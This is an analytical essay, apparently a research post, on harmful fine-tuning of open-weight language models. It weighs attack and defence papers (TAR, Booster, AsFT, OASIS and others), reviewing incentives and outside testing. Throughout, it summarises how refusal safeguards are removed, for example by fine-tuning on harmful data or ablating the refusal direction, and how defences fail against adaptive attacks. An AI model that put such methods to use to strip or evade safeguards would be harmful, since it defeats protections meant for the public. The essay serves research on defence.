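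In a 2024 version of the survey, Huang and colleagues said they concentrate on hosted services because they considered defence very hard when users control the weights, and they questioned why a developer should worry about what people do with their own copies. Other researchers may have made the same choice because a defence is easier to demonstrate, and therefore to publish, when the defender controls the training. If so, publishing incentives have drawn defence research towards hosted services and away from open weights, and a simple count of attacks and defences would not show that shift.

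### Variants among defences

Many defence papers are variants too. TAR and Booster both simulate an attack during training. Let w be the model's weights, w′ the weights after a simulated step of harmful training, and h the model's error on harmful examples, which is high if the model hasn't learned them. In the simplified form that Huang and colleagues give, the two methods minimise

TAR: (damage to ordinary behaviour) − λ × h(w′)

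Booster: (error on safety examples) + λ × [h(w) − h(w′)]

where λ sets how much the second part matters. TAR makes the error after the simulated attack as large as possible, while Booster tries to stop the attack from reducing it. Booster also does without TAR's term for ordinary behaviour, which makes training more efficient. The change may be worthwhile, but it modifies a known method in much the same way as an attack variant does.

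The survey describes several other families of this kind. Vaccine trains a model to stay safe despite small disturbances to its internal activity, and T-Vaccine varies those disturbances from layer to layer. At least three defences freeze the parts of a model that matter most for safety. These similarities, along with Zloczower and colleagues' finding that 15 defences used only two strategies, suggest that academic publishing rewards a new method with a better score, whether it attacks or defends.

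### Complaints about reviewers

Some designers of defences have nevertheless complained about how reviewers treat their work. In their 2024 survey, Huang and colleagues said that researchers widely misunderstood the subject, and they drew on their "bitter submission experiences" to advise others. They warned that reviewers might reject a defence for assuming that the developer has a collection of harmful questions with safe answers, although safety training almost always needs one. Reviewers might also demand tests on a particular version of Llama 2 because most other papers used it, or object to the choice of a hosted service. Huang and colleagues urged reviewers to concentrate on technical correctness.

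This supports Zhang's view that defences face stricter standards, but it comes from a single group, and researchers whose attack papers were rejected may have similar complaints. The group has also had three defence papers accepted since then. Booster appeared at ICLR in 2025, git-disl (the group's GitHub page) lists Antidote as an ICML paper from the same year, and *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the main track at NeurIPS. The survey's abstract and introduction no longer include the complaint.

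ICLR accepted plenty of other defences that year. In his talk, Huang listed 13 papers at the conference related to harmful fine-tuning, and most of the titles describe a defence. Only one, the paper by Qi and colleagues on durability, is mainly about testing other people's safeguards. Huang is a defence researcher, which may have affected his selection, but the list is hard to reconcile with a strong bias against defences at ICLR.

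### Novelty

Zhang argues that an attack paper can claim novelty in more ways. Its authors can find a new route of attack, try a known technique on a new target, or show that a system fails under conditions nobody had tested. After the GPT models appeared, for example, researchers wrote many papers on how to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. A later review found weak or flawed tests in many of them.

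Comparing TAR and Booster suggests that small changes can count as novel for defences as well. Zhang is more convincing about the second of the three routes, applying a known method to a new model. This is easy with an attack, but with a defence it usually means training the model again.

Conferences could ask authors to explain what new knowledge a paper is meant to provide, by stating what a well-informed reader would have expected beforehand and what the result changes. Authors could use the six grades of new knowledge to answer. This would be easy for Kuo and colleagues, who tried well-known attacks on new defences, but harder for someone who had raised a success rate from 90% to 95% on an ordinary Llama model.

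Authors can exaggerate in a statement of purpose as easily as in an introduction, so the statement would help only if reviewers checked it against earlier work. NeurIPS already tells reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method, and the statement would give them something specific to judge under that rule. It is unknown whether this would change their decisions, and Zhang leaves the design of incentives to future work.

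### One success is enough

An attack paper claims that a safeguard can fail, which a single example can prove. A defence paper claims that a safeguard holds, and a single example can disprove that. Suppose a defence has a 90% chance of withstanding each of 20 independent attacks. Its chance of withstanding all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

so there is an 88% chance that someone will have a failure to report.

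Reviewers can't remove this difference by being kinder to defences, because real attackers also need only one method that works. Zhang's better complaint is that attack researchers often choose unrealistically favourable conditions. For instance, attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model sends during training work best when each update comes from a single example.

The evidence from harmful fine-tuning doesn't suggest that reviewers insist on defences that hold in every setting. Huang and colleagues recorded which attacks designers used to test their defences. At least 26 defences were tested only against plain fine-tuning on harmful or harmless data, with no disguise or adaptation to the defence. At least six of these, including TAR and Booster, were in papers on Huang's list for ICLR 2025. If the complaints in the survey are typical, reviewers were strict about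 a defence's assumptions and choice of model but lenient about the strength of the attacks.

Giving reviewers a list of questions might correct this. Reviewers would ask people proposing a defence whether any attack used to test it exploited knowledge of how it works. They would ask people proposing an attack whether an older or simpler method would have done as well with the same number of attempts. Some of the questions about attacks could come from Rando's criteria for jailbreak papers.

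Question lists can also make reviewing worse. A reviewer who treats the list as requirements may reject a sound paper for leaving out a popular model, the kind of request the survey authors warned about. This is less likely if the list asks whether the experiments support the claim rather than which experiments the authors ran.

### Attacks are cheaper

Zhang's main example of the cost gap between attack and defence comes from hardware. Researchers can extract a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it, using ordinary laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require a new chip. The gap is also large for open-weight models. Ablating the refusal direction takes a few dollars of computing, while filtering the training data means training a model from scratch. Booster is a defence that needs relatively little computing, but according to Huang, each training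 step still takes three passes through the model, compared with one in ordinary training.

AI tools have made attack variants even easier to produce. Panfilov and colleagues had AI agents devise attack methods using a fixed amount of computing. Some of the methods the agents developed on three small models also worked on a different model with 70 billion weights that had been trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it processes. The agents therefore found methods that transfer between models as well as ways to raise one score. These attacks work through a model's input, so the experiment doesn't show how well agents would invent ways to change weights.

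AI agents are well suited to developing attack variants because a program can score each attempt automatically. A defence is harder to score, since a good result may only mean that the attacks were weak. But agents can also supply stronger attacks, which makes it easier to test a defence properly. If reviewers come to expect such tests, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend, weak defences will be harder to publish and outside testing will become easier.

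Funders and conferences could reward outside tests of published safeguards by paying for computing time or setting aside places for them. Such work can already earn a main-conference paper, as it did for Qi and colleagues at ICLR, but they found that safeguards failed. A team that spends just as long confirming a designer's claim has a less interesting result and may have more trouble publishing it, which gives testers a reason to look for failures and to stop when they find one. Conferences could avoid this by accepting a test plan before anyone knows the result, as some journals do with registered reports.

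### Every new model is a new target

Zhang notes that new models and interfaces give attackers more to break. In their survey, Huang and colleagues describe how researchers have extended harmful fine-tuning to language models for telecommunications, models that process audio, models that write gene sequences, and systems in which many participants train a shared model. Some of these papers are more informative than others. It is much less surprising that a telecommunications model can lose its refusals than that an altered gene model produced sequences that carried biological risk, which is a different danger from a chatbot that stops refusing.

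Researchers also adapt existing defences to new models. Mixing safety examples into fine-tuning data began as a protection for text models, and a later paper applied it to models that also read images. But a developer can release a new model every few months, and repeating a known attack on it takes far less time than building a defence for it.

Separate venues would let researchers publish replications and negative results. Routine results can go into a shared benchmark such as TamperBench, but surprising ones need more detail. If an established attack fails on a new model, researchers could describe their tests in a short paper, even if no one yet knows why the attack failed.

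Doctoral students get less credit for a row in someone else's table than for a conference paper, so they will have reason to write up the same result as a paper and give the method a new name. A replication venue with low prestige would have the same problem, and would change what people write only if employers and funders counted the work.

### Caps on submissions

When manuscripts take little effort to produce, a conference can also limit how many each person submits. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) describes several new limits. Since 1 October 2026, the preprint site arXiv has accepted only two submissions per person each month. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July after its submissions tripled in a year, with many people submitting four to six papers within a week or two. ICLR has announced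 limits for 2027. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) notes that the computer vision conference CVPR capped authors at 25 papers for 2026.

A strict cap could in principle favour slower work. Suppose an attack variant takes one month and has a 25% chance of acceptance, while a thorough test of a safeguard takes four months and has a 40% chance. These are the accepted papers a researcher can expect from four months of work:

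| Limit over four months | Variants only | Thorough test only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Two papers | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One paper | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With no limit on the number of papers, a researcher can expect two and a half times as many acceptances per month from variants as from the test. The test becomes the better choice only when the cap falls to one paper, because the researcher then needs the best chance of acceptance for that paper rather than the most acceptances per month.

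Actual caps are much looser. *Position* (2026), which argues for a credit system to reward good reviewing, reports that the most prolific first author at ICLR in 2025 submitted 7 papers and the next submitted 4. The most prolific last author, usually the head of a research group, submitted 34 and the next submitted 13. Among first and last authors, a cap of 25 would have affected only the person with 34. Some people are middle authors on many more papers, but they would probably take their names off the less important ones, and their teams would submit those papers anyway. *Position* concludes that caps bring marginal relief at best.

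*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by simulating a conference. The caps that conferences have adopted affected too few authors to matter. The paper also simulated ICLR's rule that newcomers may submit only one paper with no author qualified to review. This blocked 3.6% of submissions and saved about 4% of reviewing time. A stricter rule, requiring at least one author with a previous acceptance, blocked 10% of submissions and saved 10% of reviewing time. When a rule kept out a good paper, the conference accepted the next paper in its ranking, which was based on error-prone reviews.

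A tighter quota might still improve what people submit, because authors know their own work well. At ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*. But an author choosing the paper most likely to attract citations may well choose an attack, and none of these limits distinguishes a variant from a careful test. Rules based on past acceptance also restrict newcomers, who can avoid them only by finding an established co-author. Rando accepts that incremental papers help bring people into the field. A rule that shuts out newcomers could therefore remove one of the better reasons for publishing such papers, while leaving established groups free to produce more of them.

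## Whether attack papers crowd out defence work

Attack papers could outnumber defence papers ten to one without displacing any defence work. If the people who write attack variants would otherwise work on something unrelated, discouraging variants wouldn't help safeguards. Zhang's citation counts therefore can't establish crowding out, and neither can the reading list on harmful fine-tuning, which has more defence papers than attack papers.

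Between June and November 2025, the number of attack entries on the reading list grew by 67% and the number of defence entries by 70%. This weakly suggests that attack papers were not crowding out defence work, although defence work might have grown faster without the attack papers.

### What the claim needs

Attack papers leave defenders worse off only if four things are true:

1. Attack work and defence work draw on the same scarce people, reviewers, computing power or money.
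2. Without the attack papers, some of those resources would have gone to defence.
3. The extra defence work would have been useful.
4. Attack papers don't help defenders enough to make up for the loss.

Let s be the share of the effort now spent on attack papers that would otherwise go to defence. Let d be the value to defenders of a month of defence work, and a the value to them of a month of attack work. Defenders lose out if

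s × d > a

If s is 20%, a month of attack work is a net loss only if it is worth less than a fifth of a month of defence work. A month spent on a paper that explains why refusals fail could easily be worth more than that, while a month spent raising a success rate from 95% to 97% might not be.

### People, reviewers and computing power

The most direct evidence that researchers leave defence is anecdotal. The blog post *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* reports conversations with several researchers who moved away from defence because it is much harder to publish than attack work. It contrasts a year's work on a defence, which reviewers reject for not covering every threat, with three months' work on a new attack, which they accept.

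The writer doesn't say how many researchers were involved or what they did next. They may have moved to a different subject. The writer also blames the standard reviewers apply to defences. If that is the cause, fairer reviewing could bring these researchers back even if the number of attack papers stayed the same.

The evidence about reviewers is better, but it is older and concerns image classifiers. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reported that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received 50 to 100 defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Too few reviewers knew how to check these defences, so some broken ones were accepted by luck. If each paper has three reviewers, each with a 50% chance of being able to judge such a defence, then 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the papers have no competent reviewer. That is 10 papers out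 of 80.

Competent reviewers were scarce, but defence papers were the ones taking up their time. Carlini also thought that conferences rejected good defence papers that made modest claims and favoured those that claimed their defences worked under every threat model. This supports the blogger's complaint, but it is a criticism of reviewing rather than of attack papers.

Attack research may even increase the number of people who can judge defences, because checking a defence requires knowing how to break one. Xiangyu Qi led one of the October 2023 papers on harmful fine-tuning, then a study proposing a way to protect an answer's opening words, and then the outside tests of RepNoise and TAR. This is only one career, but it shows that attack and defence researchers aren't always different people competing for the same posts.

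Attack variants are least likely to crowd out defence work by using up computing power. Refusal-direction ablation on a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in 2024, so skipping a hundred such runs would save less than $500. Testing safeguards properly takes far more computing power. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations for each of 189 combinations of model and attack, or 7,560 in all, on computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation.

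No published study seems to track whether people who write attack variants would otherwise have worked on defence. Attack papers may therefore draw researchers away from defence, but this is unproven. They are unlikely to take computing power away from it.

### What defenders get from attacks

Some attack findings have led directly to defences. After Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction, Yu and colleagues used it to train models that still refuse when it is removed. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) describes ProCon, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can disturb a model's activity along that direction. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate on a Llama 3 model from 5.7% to 71.3%. With the stronger version of ProCon, the rate rose to only 37.9%, and with safety examples added as well, it rose to only 9.2%.

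This kind of protection did not depend on knowing the refusal direction. A competing method, SWAT, did somewhat better than ProCon on the Llama model without safety examples, at 31.4%, but much worse on a Qwen model, at 55.9% compared with 33.5%. Hossain and colleagues also tested the model that Yu and colleagues released, and their strongest attacks defeated it. The discovery of the refusal direction helped defenders against one attack but did not give them a general solution.

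Attacks also correct mistaken claims. In 2024 a leading security conference accepted a defence whose evaluation code contained a bug. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reported that changing one line of the code reduced the protected model's accuracy to 0%. Carlini told the authors, who proposed adding a component to prevent the attack. The claims for TAR also became more modest after outsiders tested it.

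These benefits come from new findings and from attacks on defences. A slightly better way to remove safeguards from an ordinary Llama model gives defenders little they can use, so if attack papers do crowd out defence work, the harm would be greatest where the papers are variants of this kind.

### Small variants among defences

For crowding out to matter, the extra defence work would also have to be useful, and many defence papers are themselves small variants of earlier work. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), for instance, combines two existing methods, Vaccine and Booster, into Vaccine-Booster.

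*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *One Step to the Side*, sorts 15 defences by how each prepares for a future attacker.

| Preparation | Defences |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the model safe under small disturbances | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Rehearse a short attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP |
| Scramble harmful information | RepNoise |
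| Scramble harmful information and rehearse an attack | KT-IPA |
| Tie harmful learning to a loss of ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD |

The sorting involves some judgement, because the paper's table groups AntiDote with the methods that prepare for small disturbances, while the paper's text describes it as rehearsing an attack. Either way, 11 of the 15 rely on just the first two ideas in the table.

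Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the defences on four models by continuing to train the protected models on harmful examples. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release, though the smallest increase was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the most intense training, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 were almost as harmful as the unprotected one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

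One defence, VAA, did better. It kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model initially scored 42.5% on tests of ordinary ability, against 66.4% for the unprotected one. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may have affected some of them.

A variant can still make a defence more practical. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which strengthens the attacks a model faces during training. Its designers report that it needs less adjustment across model sizes than Booster, Vaccine and TAR do. They also tested it against four kinds of adaptive attack, which is more than many designers do, although outsiders might think of others.

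### AsFT and OASIS

Two defences from leading 2026 conferences illustrate how hard it is to tell whether a variant is useful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, a paper at the AAAI conference, start from the fact that many developers release a model's weights from both before and after safety training. Subtracting one set from the other gives an "alignment direction". AsFT lets fine-tuning move the weights along this direction but penalises movement in any other:

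training objective = error on the user's task + λ × (size of the movement in other directions)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier method, Safe LoRA, made a similar correction after fine-tuning had finished.

According to the paper's summary, AsFT reduces harmful behaviour by "up to 7.60%". This figure matches its average lead over Safe LoRA across four tasks in one comparison, which used a Llama 2 model trained on data that included some harmful examples.

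| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.50% | 63.10% |
| Safe LoRA | 14.50% | 62.19% |
| Lisa | 10.80% | 63.02% |
| AsFT | 6.90% | 65.63% |

The 7.60 is a drop in percentage points, from 14.50% to 6.90%. The strongest alternative in this comparison was Lisa, which alternates between training on the user's task and on safety examples. AsFT beat it by only 3.90 points, and Lisa was slightly safer on one of the four tasks.

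OASIS works earlier, during safety training, when methods such as Vaccine apply small disturbances to the model. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS*, an ACL conference paper, that these disturbances often conflict with the direction of harmful training in a way that helps the model learn harmful behaviour. OASIS makes the disturbances perpendicular to that direction and concentrates on the layers that matter most for safety. Tang and colleagues report a harmful score about 60% lower than those of competing methods across four models and three datasets.

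OASIS's 60% is a relative reduction, while AsFT's 7.60% is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, AsFT's improvement on Safe LoRA is 7.60 / 14.50, or 52%. The two papers also use different baselines, so their figures don't show which defence is better.

Both defences belong to a growing family that restricts the directions in which a model can change. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe others. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to doubt many such methods. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, and that fine-tuning on an unrelated task initially avoids them. Because the surface that training follows is curved, its path can still bend towards them. Under these conditions, early in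 training,

- movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time
- damage grows at least with the square of that movement, and so with t⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply this minimum damage by 16. A method that checks only the initial direction would not detect the problem. This criticism may not fully apply to AsFT, because it applies its penalty throughout training, but it relies on a direction fixed in advance. Springer and colleagues did not test AsFT.

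Apparently nobody has published an independent test of AsFT or OASIS either. Neither is among the 15 defences in *A Few Steps Further* or those that Hossain and colleagues tested. OASIS has been public only since about July 2026, but the first version of *AsFT* (2025) appeared in June 2025, and its code is available.

Most defences that are tested a second time are tested in a paper proposing a rival defence. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), for example, a Qwen model had an average harmful score of 68.95 after ordinary fine-tuning, 62.80 with Vaccine, 61.08 with Booster and 6.10 with the paper's own method. Designers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

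Lisa nevertheless did well in other researchers' tests. It lowered harmful scores from 35.50 to 10.80 in the AsFT paper and from 68.95 to 34.78 in *Safety Anchor*. Both papers proposed rival methods, so neither team had a reason to favour Lisa. Lisa and AsFT both act during fine-tuning, so more work of this kind could help prevent accidental loss of safeguards and protect hosted services, but it could not stop someone from deliberately removing safeguards from a downloaded model.

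### Whether the problem is simply hard

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026), Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr offer a rival explanation for the lack of durable safeguards. They argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image classifiers, which researchers still haven't solved. One of their six case studies covers models built to resist fine-tuning.

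Even success is hard to define in this case. Rando and colleagues say that an attacker needn't preserve a model's general abilities as long as the attack extracts the harmful information, while Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model stays capable. An attack that extracts the information but damages the model's general abilities would therefore succeed only by the first standard.

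The attacker of an open-weight model is also much stronger than the attacker of an image classifier, who can change only the image. Researchers ruled out retraining the classifier because the attacker could then simply teach it to give wrong answers. A safeguard on an open-weight model has to survive changes to both the input and the weights, with no agreed limit on either.

That makes evaluation harder too. Most attacks follow gradients, which show how small changes would affect the result. If a defence makes the gradients misleading, a standard attack fails and the defence looks strong, even though a different attack would work. Someone testing an image defence has to rule this out for changes to the image. Someone testing a defence against changes to the weights has to rule it out across often about 1,000 times as many dimensions, with many more settings to get wrong.

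Experience with image classifiers supports this account. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini recalls that researchers struggled to build effective defences even though software could find essentially all the flaws automatically. (Carlini is also an author of the ICML paper, so the talk isn't independent support.)

The balance of papers on harmful fine-tuning also suggests that difficulty holds back defence work more than crowding out does. The field has about three defence papers for every attack paper, yet no safeguard has held up against the full range of outside attacks. If a shortage of defence papers were the main obstacle, this field should be well ahead of others. But most of its defences assume a hosted service, so there could still be too little work on protecting downloaded models. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a very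 hard problem gives researchers a reason to choose an easier one.

Rando and colleagues accept two purposes for attack research and want each paper to state which one it serves. One is to study real security weaknesses, where harm can be defined loosely if the danger is clear and immediate. The other is to advance scientific understanding, and here they recommend narrow, precisely defined problems. A paper that defeats a safeguard people rely on serves the first purpose and the work on refusal directions serves the second, but another small improvement in removing safeguards from an ordinary Llama model serves neither.

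Rando and colleagues also respond to two more optimistic views of the field. One is that researchers are finally tackling real problems after years on artificial ones. They grant that this may explain the change, but see little hope of solving the full problem if nobody can solve a simplified version. The other view is that preventing harmful answers should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to withhold certain information. They reply that the same information can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful question into harmless parts.

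Another optimistic view is that companies can surround a model with enough filters to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users but warn that complex, secret systems are hard to test. Filters also can't secure a downloaded model, because its user can leave them out. Finally, some people point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that better average results don't imply better protection against the strongest attack, and Young's tests of Gemma 4 suggest the same.

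Filtering pretraining data is a partial exception to their pessimism. O'Brien and colleagues set a fairly precise goal, to keep a particular body of biological knowledge out of a model, and came closer to reaching it, at least in their own tests.

### Two objections that Zhang considers

Zhang considers whether an emphasis on attacks is right for a young field, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and defences built too early may be weak or misleading. Zhang replies that researchers have studied some kinds of attack for years, and that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed.

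The second part of that reply is not very strong. A growing field keeps adding topics, and each may begin with attacks, so the overall gap can widen even as older topics mature. Zhang's more moderate conclusion, that some topics still need attacks and others now need defences, is easier to accept. For open-weight models, researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning removes refusals, so showing it again on ordinary models is no longer exploration. They know much less about emergent misalignment and about refusal in large reasoning models, where new attacks may still teach them something basic.

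The other objection is that the main obstacle is deployment, which more papers wouldn't help with. Many defences exist, but they slow a system down, make it less capable or require hardware changes. Zhang agrees that this may be true in some areas and broadens the proposal to include engineering, benchmark maintenance and better ways for companies to share what they learn. But private know-how can't replace public research, because outsiders can't examine it or build on it.

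This objection applies only partly to open-weight models. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, so at least one idea has moved from research into a widely used model. Developers of popular models don't report using tamper-resistant training, but TAR's poor record in outside tests is a good reason for caution. Better engineering can't make an ineffective defence work, and it has to happen before release because developers can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people hold.

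### Whether defence or independent testing is scarcer

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that most defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions are no longer tested against strong attacks designed for them. Designers often reuse a fixed set of old attack prompts instead. The paper judged evaluation to be worse than it was in the same field a decade earlier.

Outside testing of safeguards against changes to weights is less rare than it may seem. Qi, Kuo, Hossain and Zloczower and their colleagues have between them tested at least 16 defences, although the testing of one, LAT, was not fully independent because Casper worked on both LAT and TamperBench. The November 2025 reading list probably contained about 34 defences that act before release. The testers could have covered up to half of these, though some of the 16 may not be on the list. Defences that act during fine-tuning,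 such as AsFT, depend much more on competitors' tests.

Testing a defence can also be quicker than designing one. Carlini and three colleagues broke 13 image defences in two months, although the designers of ten of them had already tried to attack their own work. That is at most eight person-months, or less than three weeks of one person's time per defence. Carlini gives the example of a designer who had spent six months on a single defence. Testing defences for language models may take longer.

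Suppose three of 30 untested defences work. A developer who picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting one that works, and adding another defence of the same average quality won't change that. Testing all 30 would identify the three that work. At three weeks each, this would take 90 weeks, about as long as designing three or four new defences. But if none of the 30 works, testing them would only show that the field needs a different idea.

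Methods that protect refusals by training models against simulated attacks or small disturbances have failed often enough that another variant, or another test of a similar method, would probably teach little, so new ideas seem to be the greater need. Data filtering looks more promising, and the greater need there seems to be testing by people who didn't develop it.

Several kinds of data could test these judgements:

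- **Careers.** ICLR's public reviews would let someone compare researchers whose defence papers narrowly got in with those whose papers narrowly missed. If the second group more often turned to attacks, that would support the blogger's story.
- **Submission limits.** If new caps reduce the number of attack variants and the same authors then produce more defences or careful tests, the variants were probably displacing that work. If the authors simply publish less, they probably weren't.
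- **Outside tests.** A public register could record when each defence appeared, who first tested it independently and whether it held. A long list of untested defences, many of which survive once somebody tries them, would show that testers are the bottleneck. Prompt tests that nearly every defence fails would point to a shortage of good ideas.
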